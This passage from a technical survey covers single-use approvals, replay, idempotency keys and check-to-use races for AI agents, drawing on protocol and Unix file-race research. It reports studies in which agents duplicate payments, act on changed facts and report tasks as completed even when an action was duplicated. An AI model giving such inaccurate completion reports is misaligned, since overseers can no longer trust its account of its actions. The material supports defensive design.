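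Lowe (1997), in *A Hierarchy of Authentication Specification*, separated the two guarantees that this requires. Agreement, as Cremers, Mauw and de Vink (2006) put it, means that two parties are sure to hold the same values once the protocol has finished. Injective agreement adds that each completed run on one side answers to exactly one run on the other. Wilson, Asplund and Johansson, in *Extending the Authentication Hierarchy with One-Way Agreement*, write the two definitions as formulas, which look like this with S for the deployment service and P for the approver:

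```
Agreement:
∀ S P n i.  Commit(S,P,n)@i → ∃ j. Running(P,S,n)@j

Injective agreement:
∀ S P n i.  Commit(S,P,n)@i → ∃ j. Running(P,S,n)@j
            ∧ ¬(∃ S2 P2 i2. Commit(S2,P2,n)@i2 ∧ i2 ≠ i)
```

"Running" stands for the approver signing the data n, "Commit" for the service deploying based on that signature, and "@i" for the time. The first formula requires every deployment to have an approval of the same data. The second also requires that no other deployment uses that data.

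In the running example, the service could use the signed approval from 10:05 to deploy commit A to staging twice. Agreement would hold for both deployments because the approval matches each one, but injective agreement would fail because both would have the same n.

Under this formula, n needs a nonce. If n contains only the commit and the target, two deployments of the same commit to the same target break the rule, even when the approver has signed twice and wants both. A nonce makes the data in the two approvals different, so the service can allow both deployments and refuse a third.

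A proof can establish agreement without ruling out replay. Wilson and colleagues point out that a formal analysis of a draft of TLS 1.3, the protocol that secures most web connections, established only non-injective agreement. That result doesn't show that TLS sessions can be replayed, but it doesn't exclude it either. To separate the two guarantees, Kodathala and colleagues changed their model of ASU so that it no longer marked approvals as used. They could still prove that each action matched its approval, but the proof that each approval was used only once failed.

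### Saying what the approval is for

Denning and Sacco's paper also contained a flawed protocol that uses public keys. Ann signs a session key and a timestamp and encrypts them for Bob, but the signed part doesn't name Bob. He can therefore encrypt the signed part again for someone else, who will believe that Ann chose the key for a conversation with them. The timestamp doesn't prevent this because it is still correct.

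Abadi and Needham use this case to support their principle that every message should say what it means. They suggest writing the meaning as an ordinary sentence and checking that the message contains each part of it. For the approval in the example, the sentence might be "At 10:05 the approver allowed the deployment service to put commit A on staging once, as deployment 7141, before 12:00." If the signed record leaves out any of these details, the service has to infer them from context.

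Syverson's classification helps to find what is missing. It classifies each replay twice, by where the message came from and by where it ends up. Ann's repeated transfer, for instance, is a classic replay by origin and a straight replay by destination.

| Class | Example with approvals | Fact to bind |
|---|---|---|
| *By origin* | | |
| Classic replay | last week's approval supports today's deployment | time or nonce |
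| Interleaving | two deployments are under way, and the approval for one supports the other | number of the deployment |
| Run-internal | within one deployment, approval of the trial step passes for approval of the release step | name of the step |
| *By destination* | | |
| Reflection | the service's own request comes back and passes for the answer | sender |
| Deflection to a third party | an approval meant for the staging service reaches the production service | recipient |
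| Straight replay | the approval reaches the right service again, or late | nonce, expiry |

Syverson concludes that a mechanism that shows only freshness helps only against classic replays. It doesn't stop interleavings, because both approvals in an interleaving are fresh. Tying each message to its run stops interleavings but not replays within a run, and naming the sender and recipient doesn't stop straight replays. An approval record therefore needs several of these facts, not just a nonce.

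### Marking an approval as spent

The service has to check that an approval is unspent and mark it as spent in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two copies of the service can both find the approval unspent at the same moment and both deploy. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes the same race between two purchasing agents that each have permission to buy an item when the user wants only one. The system has to check the remaining quantity and reserve the item in one step.

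The idea of authority that gets used up predates agents. In a 2007 paper on consumable credentials, Bowers and colleagues expressed permissions such as opening a door once in linear logic, where a proof uses up the premises it relies on.

The effect should also happen in the same step. If the approval and the data it changes are in one database, a single transaction can update both or neither. Santos-Grueiro built services that use up a one-time grant together with the write it allows. When two services own the data, a short-lived reservation takes the place of the approval in this design.

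A payment leaves the database, though, and the bank won't join the transaction. The paying service then has to act in some order, and it may crash halfway. Suppose a user has approved one transfer of $500:

| Order of steps | State after a crash in the middle | What a retry does |
|---|---|---|
| mark as spent, then pay | approval spent, perhaps no payment | the service refuses, and the bill may stay unpaid |
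| pay, then mark as spent | payment made, approval still unspent | the service pays again |
| record the attempt with a key, pay with that key, then mark as spent | attempt recorded, outcome unknown | the service sends the same key, and the bank pays at most once |

The key in the last row is an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same across all attempts at one operation. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) builds this order of steps into a system called CapLease. An approval starts as "issued". Before calling the bank, the service moves the approval to "prepared", which only one worker can do, and computes the key from the approval record's number, the number of the permitted use and the tool's name. When the bank returns a receipt with the same key, the approval becomes "committed".

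If the service crashes after sending the transfer, it finds the approval in the "prepared" state when it restarts. It can't tell whether the bank made the payment, so it sends the transfer again with the same key. The bank then either makes the payment for the first time or returns the result of the earlier one.

A nonce and an idempotency key are both unique numbers, but a service refuses a request that reuses a nonce and returns the earlier result for a request that reuses an idempotency key. An agent retrying a payment needs an idempotency key, because it still has to learn whether the payment went through. The bank should refuse a reused key if the amount or payee has changed, since the request is then no longer a retry.

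### New tokens for an old approval

Many systems turn an approval into a single-use token, a credential that the service accepts once. Xu and colleagues point out that this doesn't prevent the approval from being reused if the agent can get another token for it. Suppose the $500 transfer succeeds but the confirmation gets lost. The agent asks again, and the issuer checks that the user approved this transfer and supplies a new token. The service hasn't accepted this token before, so it pays a second time.

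The researchers ran models from three families on 282 high-risk actions with unclear outcomes. The agents requested the same action again in 39.8% of 10,152 runs. The rate was 58% after a lost confirmation, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result and 24% after a handover or restart. Every run included an uncertain outcome, so these figures don't measure the rate in ordinary work. The agents' repeat requests were reasonable, since they had good reason to try again after hearing nothing.

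A baseline that tracked only tokens refused the old token every time but issued a new one for all 4,036 repeat requests. SUDP, a published design that issues a single-use grant for one exact operation, had the same weakness. It never accepted the same grant twice, but in all 282 test workflows it issued a new grant for an approval that had already been used.

CapLease instead keeps one lasting record for each pair of action and user confirmation, with a budget b of permitted uses, and a repeated request gets the existing record back. The design aims to guarantee

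N(effects) ≤ N(executions started) ≤ N(uses issued) ≤ b.

The record enforces the two inequalities on the right. Enforcing the one on the left also requires a bank, or other outside service, that honors the key. In 12,000 tests that killed and restarted the process at twelve points, CapLease caused no duplicate effects when the outside service honored keys. Duplicates appeared with a service that didn't honor them.

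A second version kept the same records on a server and sent the agent's software only a reference to them. It worked equally well, so the protection comes from the lasting record, not the form of the token. However, the record has to recognize repeated requests. If the software shows the user the same prompt twice and gives each answer its own identifier, one decision counts as two approvals. An agent may also phrase the same action differently. On 324 pairs of equivalent calls, rules written for each tool reduced the share not recognized as equivalent from 13.9% to 0.9%.

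### When checking before a retry isn't enough

Many outside services don't accept idempotency keys. With these services, an agent can check whether its first request took effect before trying again. This works if the request has already taken effect, but if it is still in transit, the agent finds nothing, sends another, and both take effect.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that checking alone cannot guarantee that a timed-out request takes effect exactly once. The request might never take effect, or it might take effect after a long delay. A policy that always finishes the task in the first case must resend the request by some time T. If the delay in the second case is longer than T plus the time an effect takes to become visible, the agent sees the same thing in both cases up to T. It therefore resends the request in the second case too, which causes a duplicate. The agent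 can wait long enough and then check only if the delay has a known limit.

Li also measured this in 25,930 test episodes with nine models and simulated services such as billing, email and deployment. When only the confirmation had been lost, the six strongest models checked first and duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes. When the first request was still on its way, they duplicated the action in 56%. When the network delivered a request twice, the agent saw no error, and the action was duplicated in 74%. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, so its report is poor evidence that an approval was used only once.

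Agents duplicated actions more often when they could look them up afterwards, in about 30% of episodes with faults, compared with 13% when they could not. Without a way to check, the stronger models usually asked a human operator, who could see what had happened.

In a comparison of four models, offering keys for every action reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%, even though the models were not told to use them. No duplicates occurred when an agent retried with its original key while the first request was still in transit. The duplicates that did occur with requests in transit came from agents that had sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key when they retried, which suggests that the harness should choose the key and keep it fixed. Waiting worked less well than using keys when delays were unpredictable. With an assumed limit of one hour, waiting produced exactly one effect in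 84% of episodes and took about 50 simulated minutes on average. When every service accepted keys and software attached them, the figures were 94% and 1.5 minutes.

A key doesn't establish whether the agent is still allowed to act. In *Permission to Retry*, Marla and Bhatnagar (2026) describe a refund that goes through just before its confirmation is lost. The person who requested it then loses permission to make refunds before another worker takes over. Checking whether the refund happened is separate from sending a new one, and the worker may be allowed to do only the first.

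They tested four recovery policies in scripted cases on two platforms that save and resume agents' work, LangGraph and Temporal. The results were identical on both, with 42 cases for each policy:

| Policy after an interruption | Cases handled correctly | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| send again on the old permission, with a new key | 30 | duplicates |
| check permission, then send again with a new key | 36 | duplicates |
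| send again with the original key | 31 | duplicates where the provider ignored or had forgotten the key, and requests sent after permission had ended |
| look up the earlier request and never send again | 42 | none, but 6 cases stayed unresolved |

The same team wrote the policies, the simulated provider and the checker, so the scores show how each policy fails but not how often it would fail in practice. The low score for the original key also depends on Marla and Bhatnagar's choice to require current permission for every new attempt. CapLease instead lets the service finish with the existing key if it had already prepared the payment when permission ended.

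The difference matters only if the first request never arrived, because the retry then makes a payment that nobody currently permits. If the first request did arrive, sending the same key again changes nothing. Looking up the earlier request, where the provider allows it, avoids the risk of making an unpermitted payment. While a case is unresolved, the approval should stay reserved so that no one can use it for another payment. Withdrawing the agent's credential isn't enough, because it doesn't cancel a request the agent has already submitted, as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* notes.

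### Going back to an earlier state

A record of used approvals doesn't prevent reuse if the software can restore an older copy of the record. In the audit by Kodathala and colleagues, five runtimes carried out an approved action twice after returning to an earlier saved state. Their approvals had no nonce or expiry of their own, and the mark showing that an approval had been used was part of the restored state. Agno versions 3.0.9 and 3.0.10 also ran the same approved call twice if the approval arrived twice. Version 3.1.3 runs the call only once in that case, but still runs it again after returning to an earlier state.

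The remedy is to keep the record of effects outside the saved state. *ACRFence* (2026) proposes a log of every irreversible tool call, which the software checks after a restore. If the agent requests the same action again, it gets the recorded answer and nothing runs. If it requests something different, such as a payment to another recipient, the software blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch of work. A language model decides whether two calls mean the same thing. This avoids writing rules for each tool, but a wrong judgment could let a payment through twice. Marla and Bhatnagar note that *ACRFence* demonstrated the problem but that the defense had not yet been implemented.

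Jenkins, a widely used program for building and deploying software, had a related flaw that its developers fixed in November 2024 (CVE-2024-52550). Jenkins administrators can approve the script that controls a build and later revoke that approval. But Jenkins didn't check the approval again when a user rebuilt an earlier run, so a user who was allowed to start builds could rebuild a run whose script was no longer approved. The fixed version refuses to do this.

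## When the world changes between the check and the action

An approval that names one exact action and works only once can still lead to harm if a fact it relied on changes before the action. Programmers have known this flaw, called TOCTOU (time of check to time of use), for half a century. In *Portably Solving File TOCTTOU Races with Hardness Amplification*, Tsafrir, Hertz and colleagues quote W. S. McPhee's 1974 description of it. Most of the later research was about files.

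### A file name and an open file

The standard example comes from Unix, the family of operating systems that includes Linux and macOS. Some Unix programs run with the administrator's rights no matter who starts them. One was xterm, which opens a command line in a window and can save a log of the session to a file the user names. With those rights, xterm could write to any file, so it had to check whether the user was allowed to write to the log file.

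Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, describe programs that passed a file's name to a system function called "access" to check whether the user could write to the file. If the user could, the program passed the same name to another function, "open", and began writing. If the name came to refer to a different file between the two calls, the program wrote to a file it had not checked, possibly the system's password file. The result from "access" was correct for the file it examined, but nothing tied that result to the file that "open" reached.

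A file name is a weak reference because the system looks it up again every time a program uses it. To find /reports/may/summary, the system starts at the top folder, looks up "reports", then looks up "may" inside that, then "summary". When a program opens a file, it gets a file descriptor, a number that refers directly to that file. No other program can redirect the descriptor, so two operations through it always reach the same file.

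Bishop and Dilger express the weakness of names in a formula. Let w(x) be true if someone untrusted can change x during the interval. For a file f inside the folders d₁ to dₙ,

w(d₁/d₂/…/dₙ/f) = w(d₁) ∨ w(d₂) ∨ … ∨ w(dₙ) ∨ w(f)

A name can come to refer to something else if any part of it can be changed, so it is only as stable as its least protected part. Agents use many such names, including "staging", "the latest version" and "the configured database". A commit's digest is more like a file descriptor, since it can't come to refer to different code.

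The flaw exists only if a later step in the program relies on an earlier one and someone else can change what the later step relies on in the time between them. Removing either condition fixes the flaw, so keeping the file in a folder that only trusted users can change also works. Bishop and Dilger also distinguish between a name that comes to refer to another object and an object whose content changes, and a descriptor protects only against the first.

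These flaws were common. Tsafrir and colleagues counted 450 reports of one type, involving redirected links, in the US vulnerability database by September 2007.

### Why repeating the check didn't work

Checking again after opening the file is an obvious repair that can still fail. Dean and Hu (2004), in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, proved that no fixed sequence of such checks is safe under three assumptions: the program can check permission only through the file's name, no single function both checks permission and returns a lasting reference to the file, and an attacker can always change the name in time.

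The proof represents the program's calls as a string of letters, with "a" for a permission check and "o" for any other call. Under the third assumption, the name can refer to a permitted file at every "a" and to one particular forbidden file at every "o". All the checks succeed, and all the other calls reach the same file, so the program has no inconsistency to detect. Adding checks makes the string longer but doesn't change the argument. Dean and Hu point out that the result applies beyond files, to anything a program can't check and acquire in one indivisible operation.

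They then tried to get around their own theorem by dropping the third assumption. In their scheme, the program checks and opens the file, then repeats both steps k times and confirms that it gets the same file each time. That makes 2k + 2 calls with 2k + 1 gaps between them, and an attacker has to change the name in every gap. If each change succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

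P(all succeed) = p^(2k+1)

With k = 7 and p = 0.1, the attacker's chance of success is 0.1¹⁵, or one in a million billion. Measured values of p varied widely. Without repetition, attacks succeeded 14 times in a million on a single-processor computer and 117,573 times in a million on one with two processors. In a test with deliberately easy races, five rounds of repetition cut successes from 99,992 to 550 in 100,000 attempts.

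Dean and Hu admitted that it was unrealistic to treat the races as independent and equally hard. They thought the greatest danger was an attacker who could synchronize with the program, which would bring p close to 1, and they recommended random delays to prevent this.

A year later, Borisov, Johnson and colleagues (2005) published a reply with the same main title, *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*. Their attack defeated the scheme with k = 7 in 92, 98 and 100 of 100 trials on three operating systems. A 92% success rate over fifteen races means winning each one about 99.4% of the time. An attacker could influence how long each step took and tell which step the program had reached, so the races weren't independent chance events. Even with k = 1,000, the scheme failed in 83 of 100 trials on Linux. Hu conceded that the reply had "beautifully and thoroughly demolished" the proposal.

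In 2008 Tsafrir and colleagues tried to make the idea work by checking one part of the file's path at a time, so that an attacker could no longer lengthen the time between checks. They tested it against a hypothetical attacker who was notified of every step the program took. They estimated that an attack on the most vulnerable machine with a local disk would take just over a month at k = 7 and 53 years at k = 9. With files on a network drive, an attack on one machine would take less than a year at k = 9. They said the tests weren't a proof, and that the method assumed attackers couldn't consistently slow the program down.

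*Exploiting Unix File-System Races via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* (2009) then presented an attack that defeated this defense too. The same attack defeated a monitor inside the operating system that watched for interference between a check and its use. The paper argues that such a monitor can't fully protect a program without a model of that program.

Repeating the check shortens the gap between check and action. This helps against accidents, because a colleague who edits a file isn't trying to time the change to fall in that gap. Against someone who is trying to, the defense depends on an estimate of how hard the timing is, and that estimate was wrong in both cases. To close the gap, the check and the action have to be one step that nothing can interrupt.

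### Acting on a handle

A program can do this by replacing the name with a handle as early as possible. A handle, such as a file descriptor, refers directly to one particular object. Borisov and colleagues recommend that the privileged program start a helper that gives up the administrator's rights and opens the file with only the user's rights. The operating system then checks permission as part of opening the file, and the helper passes the descriptor back. On Linux this took 135 microseconds, compared with 3 for the unsafe pair of calls and 30 for Dean and Hu's scheme with k = 7.

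An agent's harness can do something similar by looking up a name once and using the result from then on. Before asking a person to approve a deployment of the branch "release", the harness should find the commit the branch points to and show it in the approval request. Once the person approves, the harness should deploy that commit even if the branch has since moved. The agent then deploys the code the person approved, but the staging database may still have changed in the meantime.

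### Compare-and-swap and version tags

When content matters as well as identity, the service can make the change conditional on the old content. Processors have an instruction for this called compare-and-swap:

```
compare_and_swap(place, expected, new):
    if the value at place equals expected:
        write new there and report success
    otherwise:
        change nothing and report failure
```

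A processor carries out a compare-and-swap instruction as one step, so no other program can change the value between the comparison and the write. Databases can do the same with a version number. An update might set a refund limit to 150 and the version to 8, but only if the version is still 7. If the database reports that it changed no rows, another update has already changed the record.

Comparing version numbers is stricter than comparing values. If a colleague changes the limit from 100 to 50 and back to 100, the values match, but the version has risen from 7 to 9. Comparing values, or digests of them, is enough when an approval depends only on the current content, but when it depends on nobody having changed the record, the check needs a version number that never decreases.

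HTTP, the protocol of the web, offers the same mechanism through two headers, which are labeled lines sent with a message. A server can attach a version tag to anything it returns, using the ETag header. A client that later wants to change that item sends the tag back in an If-Match header, and the server must not make the change if the tag no longer matches.

Suppose an agent wants to raise a shop's refund limit from 100 to 150, and a manager approves this on the basis of version 7:

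| Time | From | Message | Version afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | agent | GET /settings/refunds | 7 |
| 10:00 | server | 200 OK, ETag: "7", limit 100 | 7 |
| 10:20 | colleague | PUT /settings/refunds, If-Match: "7", limit 50 | 8 |
| 10:20 | server | 200 OK, ETag: "8" | 8 |
| 10:30 | agent | PUT /settings/refunds, If-Match: "7", limit 150 | 8 |
| 10:30 | server | 412 Precondition Failed | 8 |

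Without the header, the agent's request would have silently replaced the colleague's 50 with 150. If the agent responds to the refusal by fetching the new tag and resending the same change with If-Match: "8", the server will accept it, even though the manager never approved tripling a limit of 50. The approval should therefore include the tag, and a new tag should require a new decision.

If-Match also prevents some duplicate changes. If the agent's change succeeds but the confirmation gets lost, a retry with the old tag fails because the first attempt already changed the version. The agent can't tell from the failure whose change caused it, so it has to read the current version to find out.

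A server that doesn't support If-Match may ignore the header and make the change anyway, so developers need to test for this. A tag also covers only one item. If the manager agreed to the higher limit because of a sales forecast in another document, the tag on the refund settings won't change when the forecast does. It may also stay the same when a permission is withdrawn.

### Locks and saved plans

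A lock prevents changes instead of detecting them. The agent takes the lock before it reads, and others have to wait until it has finished. This works well for operations that take milliseconds. But a model may take ten seconds to respond and a person may take an hour to approve, and nobody else can edit the item in the meantime. Many locks also work only if every program requests them, so a colleague's script that doesn't can still make changes.

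If an agent crashes while holding a lock, no other agent can acquire it, so locks usually expire. But a paused agent may resume after its lock has expired and continue as if it still held it. The usual fix is to number the locks in rising order and have the service reject any write with a lower number than one it has already received. So even with locks, the service has to make a comparison at the moment of the write. Wheeler (2004), in *Secure programmer*, a guide to race conditions on Unix-like systems, covers how to create lock files correctly and what to use instead.

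Terraform, a program for managing servers, networks and databases, can apply a version check to a long list of changes. It keeps a record of everything it manages, called the state, with a serial number that rises when the state changes. The "plan" command works out the steps needed to reach the desired setup and can save them to a file for review. Running "apply" with that file carries out those steps without working them out again. If the recorded state has changed since the plan was made, Terraform rejects the file as stale.

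This also normally stops a second use of the same plan, because the first use changes the state. But Terraform checks only its own record of the infrastructure. If a colleague changes a server by hand through the cloud provider's website, the record stays the same and the plan still counts as current. A team that relies on saved plans therefore needs to make its changes through Terraform or make a new plan shortly before applying it.

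| Mechanism | If something has changed | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Handle | the action still reaches the original object | changes to the object's content |
| Compare-and-swap | the service writes nothing | facts stored elsewhere |
| If-Match | the server refuses the request | other items, and servers that ignore the header |
| Lock | others can't make the change until the lock is free | programs that don't ask for the lock, and expired locks |
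| Saved Terraform plan | Terraform refuses the plan | changes made outside Terraform |

### Agents that read first and act later

In the file examples, the gap between check and use lasted microseconds unless someone stretched it. For agents, the gap is normally seconds long, because the model has to process what it has read before it acts. Yet only two of the 39 papers in Rashidi's survey focus on this problem.

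In the earlier paper, *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 tasks from AgentDojo that require at least two tool calls, in settings such as banking, travel and workplace chat. They found that 56 of the tasks include a call that reads something and a later call that assumes it hasn't changed. These pairs mark places where a change could cause harm, not cases where harm occurred.

They tried three defenses with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The first rewrote the user's request to discourage plans with a gap between the check and the action, but this only reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. Most requests were so specific that they left the agent little choice of tools.

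The second was a monitor that stopped the agent before a risky pair of tool calls. GPT-4o had decided in advance which pairs were risky, using only the tool descriptions. The monitor caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in AgentDojo's reference solutions and 14% of those in the agent's own plans. Whether a pair is risky depends on the task, which the tool descriptions don't include.

The third defense combined risky pairs of calls into single tools, so that the second call followed the first without a model step in between. In the workplace chat setting, this cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. Lilienthal and Hong call the combined tools atomic, but because a 0.07-second gap remained, the tools probably still run the two calls in quick succession. Unless the service treats both calls as one operation, another user can still make a change between them.

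With all three defenses together, the gap fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds, and the share of executed runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. The shorter gap is the clearer result. If the percentages refer to all 66 tasks, the drop in vulnerable runs is from about eight tasks to five. The 12% is also far below the 55 vulnerable plans found by hand, probably because it counts only vulnerabilities the monitor detected.

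In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source agents that operate web pages. They used nine pages of their own, which changed on a fixed schedule, and five real websites. Some changes moved things on the page, such as a pop-up covering a button. Others changed a value, such as a ticket price that rose from $500 to $700 after the user had set a limit of $600. In the rest, something expired, such as a one-time password.

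| Change on the page | Cases | Agents that failed every case | Agents that passed every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Values | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| Expiry | 2 | 10 | 0 |

The three agents that coped with layout changes select a button by its identity in the page's code, while the other seven click on a position on the screen. Selecting by identity works like a handle and has the same limit that Bishop and Dilger described for files. The agent reaches the right "Buy" button but doesn't learn that the price has changed.

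To fix this, Jiang and colleagues had the browser record changes to the page's structure, text and element sizes while the model was processing. Just before acting, the software checks this record and, if anything relevant has changed, cancels the action and alerts the user. They tested this on one of the ten agents, a sample application from OpenAI, with ten runs of each case. The agent failed all 14 cases without the check, even when its instructions warned it to watch for changes, and failed none with the check.

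The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step, while the model typically took 5 to 15 seconds to think. The researchers didn't measure how often the check would interrupt ordinary work, and they acknowledge that rotating advertisements and other harmless changes can trigger it. The zero also reflects only avoided mistakes, so a canceled purchase counts as a success even if the user still has no ticket.

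A gap of about 0.13 seconds remained between the last look at the record and the click. To test whether an attacker could exploit it, Jiang and colleagues timed page changes for when they expected the click. The attack succeeded in 2 of 1,000 trials when the changes came at a fixed time and in 3 of 1,000 when the times were random. They consider the risk low because a website can't observe how long the model thinks. Dean and Hu relied on a similar assumption about timing. The low rate may not last if a website can predict or influence when the agent acts.

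Jiang and colleagues therefore propose that browsers let an agent submit a click together with a condition, such as a digest of the relevant part of the page, and carry out the click only if the condition still holds, much as If-Match does for HTTP requests. They also suggest letting an agent briefly lock part of a page so that it can't change. Neither would help if the shop's price had changed on the server but not yet on the page. To catch that change, the shop would have to accept the expected price as part of the order and refuse the order if the price had changed.

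### Ordinary changes without an attacker

Nobody has to attack an agent for its information to go out of date. Rapoport (2026), in *When Your Coding Agent Acts on a Fact That Changed*, tested this at Backslash Security, a company that sells protection for coding agents. Claude Code first read a configuration file. Then something changed in an ordinary way, such as a switch to another branch of the code, and nothing told the agent. Finally, it received a routine request that depended on the value it had read. Each model had twelve runs per scenario, with no person present to approve anything:

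| What changed after the reading | Error | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| login requirement switched on | production settings with the requirement off | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| secret key replaced after a leak | old key in the deployment script | no key written | 12 of 12 |
| database moved to a new address | old address in the code | 11 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| cleanup script now points to production | script run on production data | 10 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

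Rapoport ran matching controls in which nothing changed between the two steps, and none of them wrote a wrong value. One pair was uninformative because a permission rule blocked the cleanup script from running. That pair came from another version of the cleanup test, which requested only the cleanup. In the version in the table, the cleanup was one item on a list of chores, and the controls left production untouched.

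The experiment is small, and the company has a commercial interest in the result. The rates varied between batches. Sonnet wrote the old database address in 5 of 6 runs in one batch and 11 of 12 in another. The "databases" were short text files. In all five runs in which Opus cleared the production data, it restored the file from the project's version history, but a typical production database couldn't be restored that way.

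In the seven cleanup runs without errors, Opus reread the configuration just before acting, saw that it now pointed to production, and stopped. In eight of the twelve runs of the test with the secret key, Sonnet wrote a script that reads the key each time it runs, so the script can't contain an old one. In the other four, Sonnet proposed this approach and asked before writing anything.

If a file has changed since the agent read it, Claude Code blocks the agent from writing to that file until it reads it again. This rule never applied in Rapoport's writing tests, because the agent read a value in one file and wrote it into another. A harness could extend the protection by recording which files a new file's values came from and checking those files for changes too.

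Rapoport recommends rereading values at the moment of action and showing approvers which database a command will affect. Rereading would have prevented these errors, but it still leaves a short gap before the action in which the values could change. The cleanup script could close that gap if the command included the name of the expected database. The script would read the configuration once, stop if it named a different database, and otherwise clear the database named in that reading.

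## Withdrawn approvals and approvals assembled from parts

A version check can't detect that someone has withdrawn an approval. If a manager approves deploying commit A to staging at 10:05 and withdraws the approval at 10:40, the commit, the target and the staging database stay the same. Neither a digest comparison nor an If-Match header therefore stops the agent from deploying at 11:00.

The check misses the withdrawal because a separate approval service, not the deployment service, stores the approval. A third system, such as the harness, may record whether someone has canceled the agent's run. Each system can change its own records without affecting the version numbers in the others. Santos-Grueiro therefore proposes a rule called commit-time authorization (CTA). At the moment a service makes a lasting change, at least one justification for exactly that change must be complete and current.

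### Five claims in one justification

A justification is a set of signed claims from the owners of the relevant facts:

| Claim | What it establishes | Typical owner | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | the permission still stands | approval service | the approver withdraws it |
| Premise | the outside facts are unchanged | service that holds the ticket or file | the ticket moves to a new version |
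| Dependency | the required earlier steps are done | harness or another worker | a finished step is withdrawn |
| Binding | the claims are about this exact action | software that builds the request | a button now changes another account |
| Eligibility | this run or branch of work may still make changes | harness | the user cancels the branch |

A policy lists the claims that each kind of change needs. Every policy requires a grant and a binding, while the other three depend on the case. In simplified notation, if C is the set of justifications that the agent presents and J is one of them,

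```
Valid(J) = Complete(J) ∧ Authentic(J) ∧ Coherent(J)
           ∧ Grant(J) ∧ Premise(J) ∧ Dependency(J)
           ∧ Binding(J) ∧ Eligibility(J)

the service may act  ⇔  ∃ J ∈ C. Valid(J)
```

"Complete" means J contains every claim the policy lists. "Authentic" means the right owner signed each claim, and "coherent" means all the claims carry the identifier of the same justification. The other five conditions must hold when the service acts, not just when the agent last checked them.

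Without coherence, a service can accept an approval that nobody gave. Santos-Grueiro shows this with a support ticket. One approver gives approval 3 when the ticket is at version 7. The ticket then changes to version 8, and approval 4 is given for that version and later revoked. Approval 3 is never revoked.

| | Approval 3 | Approval 4 | Check of each slot separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | live | revoked | live, from approval 3 |
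| Version approved | 7 | 8 | 8, from approval 4 |
| Version now | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Result | refuse | refuse | accept |

A program that looks for a live grant finds one, and a program that looks for a premise matching the current ticket finds one too. But the only person whose approval still stands approved an older version, and the only approval of the current version is gone. The mistake is in the order of the logic. CTA requires

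∃ J. (Grant(J) ∧ Premise(J))

whereas the faulty check only establishes

(∃ J. Grant(J)) ∧ (∃ J. Premise(J))

The rule still allows alternative justifications. If approval 4 were live, a mixture of the two approvals would fail, but approval 4's own justification would pass, so the change could go ahead. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, had already required a single live grant to cover everything an action does. Santos-Grueiro extends this requirement to facts that belong to other owners.

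Matching identifiers help only if issuers use them properly. If an issuer reuses an identifier, or signs a version-8 premise for approval 3, the claims will match but the result will be wrong. There is no sign yet that this fault has caused harm in practice. None of the seventeen repaired product flaws involved it, and Santos-Grueiro had to construct the cases that show it.

### Checking again at the moment of the change

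Santos-Grueiro built CommitGate, which goes through the agent's justifications in order, verifies their signatures, looks up the current facts and picks the first justification that passes. This early check can save work and show which claim is missing, but it can't authorize the change, because an approver may withdraw approval between the check and the write. The service that makes the change therefore has to repeat the check in the same indivisible step as the write.

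When CommitGate rechecks an approval, it should search all the approvals again and proceed if any of them still allows the change. Suppose it picks one approval, and the approver then withdraws it while a second approver's approval still stands. If CommitGate rechecked only the first approval, it would refuse a change that the second approver still allows.

To find which part of the design prevents unauthorized changes, Santos-Grueiro ran eight cases on three small services under four setups, for 96 runs. Half the cases were authorized, and all four setups allowed them. Each setup also faced twelve unauthorized changes. The setup with no checks made all twelve, and the one that reread the resource just before writing made nine. A service that checked every claim under its own lock made none, with or without CommitGate in front of it. So a service that can do the full check itself doesn't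 need CommitGate for safety, although CommitGate did identify the missing claim in three cases where the service alone only refused the change.

### Carrying an approval from one service to another

A ticket service can lock its own records while it writes, but it can't lock the approval service's records. Even if it rereads the approval just before writing, the approval could be withdrawn between the two steps. Santos-Grueiro prevents this with a reservation, a short-lived permit that the approval service issues for one exact change. The reservation specifies the original grant, the policy version, the change, the ticket version, an expiry time and a nonce. The ticket service verifies the reservation and marks it as used in the same transaction as the write.

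In one experiment a model prepared a ticket update, and the approval then changed while the ticket stayed at version 7. Each combination of case and defense ran fifteen times, always with the same result:

| Case | If-Match | Reread both services | Reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | writes | writes | writes |
| Approval withdrawn before the last check | writes without permission | refuses | refuses |
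| Approval withdrawn after the last check | writes without permission | writes without permission | refuses |
| A fresh approval replaces the old one | writes | writes | writes |

The drawback is that a reservation can outlast the approval behind it. If the manager withdraws after the approval service has issued the reservation, the ticket service isn't notified and accepts the reservation until it expires. In a simulated case, the approval service issued a reservation at tick 10 that was valid through tick 12. The approver withdrew at tick 11, but the ticket service would still have made the change at tick 12, and it refused only at tick 13.

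Clock errors make the period slightly longer. Let τ be the reservation's lifetime, and let each service's clock be within ε of the true time. If the approval service's clock is fast by ε, it stamps an expiry that is ε too late. If the ticket service's clock is slow by ε, it reaches that expiry another ε late. The last possible use is therefore

t(use) ≤ t(issue) + τ + 2ε

If a reservation lasts one second and clocks are within a millisecond of true time, a withdrawn approval can remain usable for at most 1.002 seconds after the reservation is issued. The ticket service still checks the ticket's version, so a change to the ticket stops the write immediately. But the approval service checks dependencies and eligibility only when it issues the reservation, so canceling the agent's run afterwards doesn't stop the write. An organization that can't accept this delay needs reservations it can revoke,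 or a joint transaction across both services.

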